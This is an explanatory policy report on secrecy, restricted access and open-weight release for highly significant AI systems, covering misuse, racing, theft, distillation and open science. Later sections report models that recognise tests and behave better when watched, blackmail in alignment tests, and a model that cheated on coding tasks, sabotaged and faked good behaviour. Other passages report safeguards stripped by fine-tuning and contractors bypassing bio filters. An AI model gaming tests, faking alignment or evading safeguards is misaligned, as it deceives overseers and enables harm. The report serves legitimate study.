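# Secrecy, restricted access or open release for the most significant AI systems

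## What can be disclosed or withheld about an AI system

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide how much to disclose about each one and who can use it. For most software, this is an ordinary commercial decision. But a few AI systems can shift markets, state power or national security, so the decision affects people who have no part in making it. In this report, "highly significant systems" means these few, whether or not they are dangerous in themselves. Does the economic and political importance of such a system justify withholding it, or even knowledge of it, from others?

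*Disclosure* is telling others about a system's existence, abilities, risks, methods or code. *Release* is letting others use the system, through a hosted service or by publishing its *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. A developer can do a lot of one and little of the other. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that it had published very little about how it tested its language model Llama, whose weights anyone could by then download, whereas OpenAI had documented its closed models ChatGPT and GPT-4 at greater length.

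### What a developer can open or close

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the time could have been more open, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen in on meetings.

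The most basic fact a developer can withhold is that a system exists. Fortune (2026) reported that the public learned of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that early-access customers were already testing, through a data leak in March 2026. A developer can also describe a system's abilities without releasing it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported test scores for the text generator GPT-2 when nobody outside the company could run the full model. GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the previous record was 63.7%.

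Developers can also disclose or withhold the results of safety tests. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it reported that copies retrained for harmful purposes had stayed below its thresholds for high capability, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. Developers can disclose their goals and plans without revealing technical details. In its charter, published the year before GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

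A developer can release some of a model's methods, code, data and weights while withholding the rest. For GPT-2, OpenAI published the code for generating text and a paper on the method, but withheld the training code and the dataset of 8 million web pages. It released part of the dataset three months later. Code can also become public against its owner's wishes, as when Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding tool Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Some developers also publish a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for R1 in January 2025.

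These items differ in what an outsider can do with them. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, separated strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on an ethics board) from technical information (papers, data, code). She thought code was riskier to share than papers or data, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. She proposed publishing the code that defines what a system optimises for, so that the public can check it, and withholding the code that does the optimising. Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques and goals to be generally good, and openness about capabilities to be mixed. He had doubts about sharing science and source code, because doing so could make a race between developers closer.

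Neither writer listed weights separately, which was reasonable at the time. Most of the present argument is about weights. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and anyone who obtains its weights can run it without repeating that spending.

### The range of release

Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Merging their finer levels and adding one for release to selected users gives five levels.

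| Form of release | Who can use the model | Example | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | The developer's own staff | Flamingo (Google) | Everything |
| Restricted release | Selected users, for a time or indefinitely | The largest GPT-2, from May to November 2019 | Everything, if the model stays on the developer's servers; very little, if users receive the weights |
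| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 | The developer can log use, block accounts, and update or retire the model for everybody |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | The developer can offer a new version, but cannot see private use or recall copies |
| Fully open | Anyone, with training data and code as well | A Swiss national model | The same as for open weights; outsiders can also study and repeat the training |

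Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, so the provider can inspect any request, refuse it or cut the user off. Some companies offer only an app. Others let customers' programs call the model directly, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples.

The major step in opening up a model is moving from hosting it to releasing its weights. As Bengio and colleagues explain, people who download a model can strip out its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot push a repair to their computers. Sites such as Hugging Face can take copies down, which stops many casual wrongdoers, but determined ones will find a copy stored elsewhere. A business that has built the model into its product also inherits the model's flaws. Developers can release the weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Moonshot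 AI, for instance, first offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised the weights within ten days, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its data and training code stay private. Many people call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Meta's Llama models, for example, have restrictive licences and come without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open source, covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla's example of a fully open model is a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

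Control over one model is worth less when outsiders can get the same capability elsewhere. A *substitute* is any other way to get it, such as a rival model, stolen weights, or a copy made by *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. At the end of 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. Substitutes make it necessary to measure a release's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues point out that even if each release adds only a little risk, the total over many releases can be large.

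### Significance and danger

A model that could do much of the work of an office, such as drafting contracts and reconciling accounts, would be highly significant. A firm that alone controlled it could undercut competitors in dozens of trades, and governments would want it for themselves and perhaps want to deny it to rivals. But if the model gave no help with weapons, a stranger with a copy could not do anything terrible with it. Hardly anyone would pay for a narrow model that designs toxins, and it would not affect markets, but a stranger with a copy might kill people.

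The reason to restrict a model that designs toxins is that people could use it to cause harm, and this holds even if the model has no commercial value. Restricting a model that does office work requires a different reason, such as profit, a national lead, or fear of what sudden automation would do to employment, and critics can object to each of these that the public loses by the secrecy. The categories overlap. A capable enough toxin model becomes a matter of national security, and leading models are general-purpose, so the same weights may draft contracts and also help with an attack. A company that hosts such a model can try to refuse requests for help with an attack while still drafting contracts, but publishing the weights gives users both capabilities.

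Bond markets offer some evidence that the choice between open and closed release matters economically. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tracked US Treasury yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. In the fifteen trading days either side of a typical closed release, long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. They rose by about as much around a typical open-weight release, so the two kinds together roughly cancelled out. The difference was linked to whether people could download the model, and the model's strength had no clear effect. Investors may be forming a view about who will collect the gains from AI. But Björkegren leaves several explanations open, and the result assumes that companies don't time open and closed releases differently around other market news.

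### From GPT-2 to the open-weight models of 2026

In the best-known early case of withholding a model because of its dangers, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a much smaller version. It held back the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights), fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. OpenAI called this approach *staged release*, which means releasing a family of models gradually so that people have time to assess each one and its effects before the next. It released the full model nine months after the announcement.

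By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It knew misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from the version half its size. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

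It is hard to credit the withholding for this quiet outcome. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a 2019 newsletter item, and two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling rebuilt it that August. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth abusing. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable. It had acknowledged from the start that others could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

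OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors closed and their training procedures secret, and much of the industry did the same with its own models. Björkegren recounts that some observers noted the secrecy began at about the time the models became economically useful.

Meta tried something in between with Llama, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. A week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan and spread from there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Llama was now in the worst position, still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Meta had given approved researchers the weights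 themselves, so once those leaked, it could no longer control who used them. In their U.S. Senate letter, Blumenthal and Hawley argued that developers can update and control a centralised model more effectively, though they granted that open models help research and can keep a few firms from dominating the field. Meta at first fought to have the copies taken down, but in July it released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download.

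Strong open-weight models then came increasingly from China. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests in January 2025, and by August a Qwen model from Alibaba was the top open-weight entry on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. That month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

In early December 2026 the best public model is closed, and the best open one is about three months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open leader, had 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The lag at launch has shown no clear trend: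 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and put the average lag at four months in May 2026.

Open models lag somewhat further behind in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, reports that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months with an earlier model, GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with internal-only models, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind the best existing system may be longer.

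### The three positions

The success of Chinese open-weight models brought the dispute to Washington in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering measures that included sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distilling American models. A letter dated 24 July, eventually signed by 235 companies, defended open weights, arguing that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, according to Axios (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Its chief executive still called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and Anthropic asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, instead of a ban.

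Advocates of restriction argue that developers or governments should keep the most capable systems, and some knowledge of them, from the public for as long as wide access could cause grave harm or give away a strategic lead. Advocates of open release say that science needs models outsiders can examine, and that secrecy increases *market power*, a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or exclude rivals without losing its business. A dominant firm that denies others an input they need may commit a *refusal to supply*, which competition law sometimes forbids. Others take a middle position and would give selected users, such as security researchers, access to a powerful system before everyone else.

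## The case for restricting disclosure

People want to restrict the most capable AI systems for different reasons. Some fear what criminals and terrorists would do with a powerful model. Others fear that developers who share their methods will end up in a race too close for anyone to slow down, or that their country will lose its lead over rival states. Each fear is a reason to withhold something different. Someone who worries about terrorists can let a developer publish papers about a model as long as the weights stay private, but someone who worries about a race has to worry about the papers too, because they can spread the developer's methods.

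### Misuse

The misuse argument has three premises. A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the model. Some models can help people cause very serious harm. In some fields, attackers can cause that harm faster than anyone can prepare for it. Where all three premises hold, the developer should keep the weights private, because it could never undo their release.

Loss of control is the easiest premise to establish, because a developer cannot monitor, repair or recall a downloaded copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that safety tests also lose much of their value. A developer tests one model before release, but users then fine-tune it, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and upload the results for others to alter again. Nobody has to test these versions before using them.

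Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. If a model passes a test because it refuses dangerous requests, the result is weak evidence of what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

Hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers stripped GPT-4's protections through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offered to customers. But a provider can notice this and close the account. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases of misuse that it had disrupted since the previous December. They included cyberattacks, state surveillance, weapons software and biological research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic could not have stopped these people if they had been running Claude on their own computers.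 However, it can report only the misuse it noticed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a statement the company published in July 2026 that broad access to AI could help attackers more than defenders. He worries, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", as it was with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Defenders could get the same model on the same day and still be years behind, because they would have to run trials, build up production and vaccinate people. The companies that signed that month's open letter expected broad access to help defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted rigorous testing before release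 to settle such questions.

Amodei wanted mandatory testing rather than a ban on open weights. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American businesses, but he saw no safety benefit in it because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to attempt an attack. The tests he wanted would look for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment being whether a model does what its developers intend). To be effective, he added, the testing would have to be global and include China, which has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. He also left open the possibility that better training methods could make open weights safer.

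Restriction would have to be global because users could otherwise turn to substitutes. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so an American developer that withholds its weights delays general access to that level of ability by about that long, unless the developers of open models hold back too. The lag in biology could be different. A three-month delay could matter a good deal in computer security, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but it matters much less in biology if defence takes years. Amodei's example is therefore a good reason to keep such a capability out of circulation, but it gives little reason to expect one company's restraint to achieve much. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless of the rules. They expect restriction to make the spread of the most capable models rarer and more expensive,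 but not to end it.

Restricted access can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this only from an outside tip in April 2026, which suggests its monitoring was weak. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes, which no developer could do after publishing a model's weights.

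One can also accept that attackers have the advantage and still want open models. In a working draft on AI and security policy, ekr (2026) judged that AI currently favours attackers in computer security and may do so for some time, but still considered open-weight models from trusted providers critical, because users of a hosted model must send the provider their data and trust its answers. OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, objected in a cybersecurity plan to confining the best cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations, arguing that national resilience depends on many defenders, including local governments, banks and software suppliers.

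### Racing between developers

The racing argument assumes that openness narrows the gap between developers, that making an advanced system safe takes time or reduces performance, and that a developer with rivals close behind will be reluctant to accept the delay or the lower performance. It doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Bostrom made the argument in 2017 about the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI.

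He reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms and source code, they can differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. He asked what happens if a developer has a working system but needs another six months to design, install and test the means of controlling it. Some of that work may have to wait until the system is finished, because it depends on the system's details.

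If the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader can do the six months of safety work and still be first by six months. If the nearest rival is two months behind, it will have a working system when the leader still has four months of safety work left. A careful rival would then start its own six months of safety work and finish after the leader, but a careless one would launch immediately. The leader can foresee this, so it has a reason to skip the safety work too.

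The danger grows with the number of rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has a one in ten chance of being careless. The chance of a careless launch is then 10% with one rival close behind, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. Bostrom gave no such figures, but he expected a large enough group to include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. He also thought a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

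Safety measures may also make a system perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer using the safe design would fall behind if its lead were short, but a long lead would give it time to improve the design or persuade others not to launch the unsafe one.

In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That would be just enough for six months of safety work. But the estimate is for the whole country, and an American company that paused for six months would also have to worry about other American companies.

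On this argument, even news of what a system can do may be harmful. Bostrom cited a simple model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which more transparency about capabilities makes the AI race more dangerous on average, even if it reveals nothing about how the systems are designed. But the same news also helps governments and the public prepare.

Bostrom also saw advantages in a close race. One developer is then less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. He illustrated how secrecy favours large groups with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an advanced AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, someone working alone finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*). A group of *n*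 people who share ideas only with each other finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). Since success requires all *k* ideas, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

If a group of ten and a lone researcher both work in secret for a year, and each person finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 a year, the group is 6.6 times as likely to build an AI that requires one idea. If the AI requires three ideas, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If everyone publishes instead, and the winner is whoever adds the last idea to a common stock, a group's chances rise only in rough proportion to its size, so openness helps small teams. But Bostrom noted that if a single new algorithm were enough to set off very rapid progress, a small team could find it and take control of the future. And if hardware were the bottleneck, openness would favour whoever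 already had the money to buy computers.

A close race with many developers would also make worldwide coordination less likely. Bostrom called a fully coordinated world a *singleton*, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a dictatorship or an arrangement in which many people share power. He worried about a world without a singleton because a destructive microbe, for example, might become cheap to engineer but remain very expensive to defend against. With many independent powers, one of them would probably release it sooner or later, perhaps by accident. He therefore counted the loss of coordination as a disadvantage of openness.

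The balance of these effects depends on how much weight future generations get. Bostrom judged that if they count as much as people alive today, the political effects of a closer race are negative overall, in addition to the damage to safety. If people alive today count for more, a close race is easier to defend, because it gives each of them a better chance of some share in an enormously rich future, and having any share at all matters far more to a person than how large it is.

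Secrecy gives a developer time but doesn't ensure that the developer spends it on safety. It also keeps out the people most likely to notice a mistake. Bostrom observed that developers can more easily deceive themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outsiders may correct that bias. He therefore wanted developers to let outside researchers contribute to safety work where this would not reveal too much. He also thought that developers would have less reason to hurry if they expected to share in the benefits even after losing the race.

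Bostrom argued that publishing research while advanced AI is still far off does little to make the final race closer, because the information would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could publish freely at first and stop later, much as OpenAI did. But if it can stop whenever it likes, nobody can treat its early openness as a promise to share the results. The racing argument is therefore strongest for technical methods close to those used in the most advanced systems, and weak for safety findings and older research.

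### Strategic advantage, theft and copying

A model can be worth stealing even if outsiders could not use it to cause harm. A government that obtained the office-work model from the previous section could give it to its own industries and ministries. The strategic argument for secrecy depends on that value and on three assumptions: that a state gains power by having a system its rivals lack, that the rivals could not soon build an equal one themselves, and that the owner can keep them from taking it.

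Amodei gave this kind of concern priority over misuse. He feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to impose extreme repression on its own people. He thought it made no difference whether such models had open weights, and that the most dangerous might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He proposed stopping sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and acting against large-scale distillation. Withholding American weights would deny China a free copy of an American model, though China could still train its own.

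Weights are an attractive target for theft because they contain the results of everything that went into training. In a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs the model's architecture, or basic structure, but RAND thought this was harder to protect than the weights and that a thief could infer it from them.

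RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. The methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in armed. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The researchers then defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop at each level.

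| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | One safeguard at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
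| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built facilities and hardware, planned years ahead |

The hardware limit at level 4 works because the weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, while the text the model produces takes up very little. If a connection carries only one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy one terabyte, which gives guards time to notice.

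The leading American companies do not seem to have reached level 4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the newspaper's sources placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes both as below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic said that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer could stop them.

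This seriously weakens the strategic argument. If a foreign intelligence agency can steal the weights, withholding them from the public mainly affects people who wouldn't steal them, including scientists and small companies at home. No theft has been publicly confirmed, but that is not very reassuring, since many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of such state attacks they knew of never became public. Still, theft is risky and may fail, whereas publishing the weights gives them to every rival. IFP, a think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach level 5.

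Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six companies based in China had used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). According to Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), such campaigns aim to collect a model's answers and work out how it reasons. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal. Distillation requires much less computing than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the limits on chips.

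Distillation uses the outputs of the hosted service, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop it. A developer can limit accounts and look for suspicious patterns of use, but to rule out distillation entirely it would have to keep the model internal and give up the income from selling access. Followed consistently, the strategic argument therefore supports much more secrecy than most of its advocates ask for.

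In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to know-how, the techniques that make models better, and found 44 ways to steal it. These techniques are hard to guard because they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. The main defence they propose is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what the job requires. Stopping highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers who cannot talk freely to colleagues will probably work more slowly, so a country that protects its lead this way could lose some of it.

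No one can be sure how large America's lead over China is, either. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well be keeping very good systems private, and called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume that the best systems are American.

### The nuclear precedent

Advocates of secrecy sometimes compare AI with nuclear physics, where scientists and then governments withheld research. In early 1939, soon after the discovery that uranium atoms can split, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. The reaction depended on how many neutrons each split atom released, and Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep their measurements private. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* in March and again in April, and the Americans then published too.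 On 24 April two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of an enormously powerful new explosive.

Szilard had more success the following year. Fermi withheld his finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and American journals began to hold back papers on fission. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. The secrecy was itself a clue to the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

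After the war Congress made secrecy the default. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment of its creation until the government declassifies it. The rule appears to cover even information that a private citizen works out from public sources, but the courts have never settled whether it can. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to secret documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material. Secrecy had also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one with the help of spies in 1949, four years after the United States.

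In one respect, secrecy was easier in 1939, because only a few laboratories could do the decisive measurements. Even then, one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard's first attempt at it. Many more people can now do advanced AI research, and Chinese companies publish strong models as part of their business.

The larger difference is that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. These are hard to make, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide, so governments could control the material even after the knowledge spread. A model's weights are the finished product. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can use them, and copying them costs almost nothing. The closest thing to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, which may be why Amodei puts chips ahead of secrecy. But chips do more to limit who can train a leading model than who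 can run a stolen one.

A "born secret" rule would also be much harder to write for AI. Congress could define bomb designs and weapons fuel fairly narrowly, and few civilians needed the details. But the methods behind a dangerous model are mostly the same as those behind a translation program or a coding assistant. A rule broad enough to cover every important advance would classify much ordinary computer science. A narrow rule, such as one covering the results of tests on biological weapons, would be closer to the nuclear one.

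### The interests of the companies that restrict

Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when there are few open ones. After Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter, Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business, as Axios reported. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's largest closed-model rivals, signed after first abstaining, so selling closed models doesn't determine which side a company takes.

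Amodei's rejection of a ban counts in his favour, since a ban would have helped his company. But the measures he supports would help it too, because restricting chips and distillation would weaken the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. This doesn't refute his argument about viruses, but it means Anthropic should not be the only judge of which models are too dangerous to release. Bostrom noted that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they are, and can easily use that belief to justify keeping others out. Mandatory testing would partly answer this objection if the testers have no stake in the result.

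The companies' spending on security offers another way to judge them. A closed developer protects its sales by withholding weights from the public, but guarding those weights against foreign spies costs money and hinders its researchers. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' cybersecurity budgets do not match their own warnings about risk, Faisal reports. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic says it is investing heavily in better security.

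## The case for open release from open science

Even advocates of secrecy admit that it keeps out people who might notice a developer's mistakes. Supporters of open science think this is a very serious drawback. They argue that nobody should rely on a claim about an AI system until outsiders have had a fair chance to prove it wrong, and that outsiders often need the system itself to do so.

### Why scientists share findings

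*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), the classic sociological account of this principle, described the norms that scientists expect each other to follow. They should judge a claim by the same criteria whoever makes it, put the work above personal gain, and suspend judgment until they have examined the evidence. They should also treat findings as common property. Merton reasoned that because every discovery builds on earlier ones, it belongs to the scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Secrecy, he wrote, "is the antithesis of this norm". Scientists admired the chemist Henry Cavendish for his talent but disapproved of him for leaving important discoveries unpublished.

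Replication and criticism depend on this sharing. Merton thought fraud was very rare in science, but he saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest than other people. He attributed the rarity of fraud to checking, since other experts can repeat an experiment and rivals have a reason to. He expected this checking to weaken where experts deal mainly with laypeople, who cannot judge their work. AI companies are partly in that position, because they publish test scores and safety results for customers and officials who mostly cannot verify them.

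Merton knew that business works differently from science, and cited an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public. His norm therefore cannot oblige a company to publish. But if a company presents its results as science and asks others to rely on them, for instance by reporting that a model is safe, those people can reasonably ask for the means to check the results.

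### What outsiders can do with weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) found that models available only as a hosted service are unsuitable for most research on how language models behave and why.

Providers change their models, sometimes without announcing it, and retire old ones. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison, because both versions are no longer available. Providers could promise to keep old versions available, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that gave adequate assurances. A researcher who has downloaded the weights can run the same version indefinitely.

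The provider of a hosted service may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the model. If the service answers an arithmetic question correctly, a researcher cannot tell whether the model or a calculator worked out the answer.

The third problem is that the service usually returns only text, while the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Suppose a passage describes a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test a model's understanding of the physical situation by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", which reveals much more than the single word the model happens to produce.

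Hosted models are good enough for some purposes. One success proves that a system can do a task, and mathematicians can check a proof wherever it came from. Research on how people use commercial products has to study those products.

| Research task | Ordinary hosted service | Open weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
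| Repeat an experiment on the same version years later | Only if the provider keeps that version | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes |
| Read or alter the model's internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model to test its safeguards | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning, and within its limits | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether the training data contained the test questions | No | Rarely with confidence | Yes |
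| Repeat the training | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Recent work on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, shows why access to a model's internals is valuable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, which makes the result misleading. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers reworded questions until a model's answers about whether it was being tested were less accurate than guessing. Yet a probe they had trained, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, still scored at least 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone who could see only the model's answers would have concluded that it could not tell when it was being tested.

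Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the activity of two sizes of Olmo 3 and a small Qwen3 model in the direction associated with tests, the models mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers compared several stages of Olmo's training, back to the base model, so they needed the intermediate versions as well as the final weights. Olmo's developer publishes both.

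Open weights let outsiders check a company's methods too. Anthropic had used this kind of steering to suppress evaluation awareness during safety tests. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiments on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, and added control directions derived from unrelated material, such as sentences about where a book was placed. The control directions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail as much as the original ones did, according to Smith in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-written summary of the team's post. If so, a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that a change in evaluation awareness caused it. The team could test the method but not whether Anthropic's own result holds for Claude, which would require access to Claude's internals.

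Outside researchers have used retraining in a similar way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a model from a commercial training pipeline that learned to cheat on coding tasks, then went on to commit sabotage and fake good behaviour. Other researchers later produced a similar range of bad behaviour by retraining open-weight models, and found that seemingly harmless rewards could be enough to cause it.

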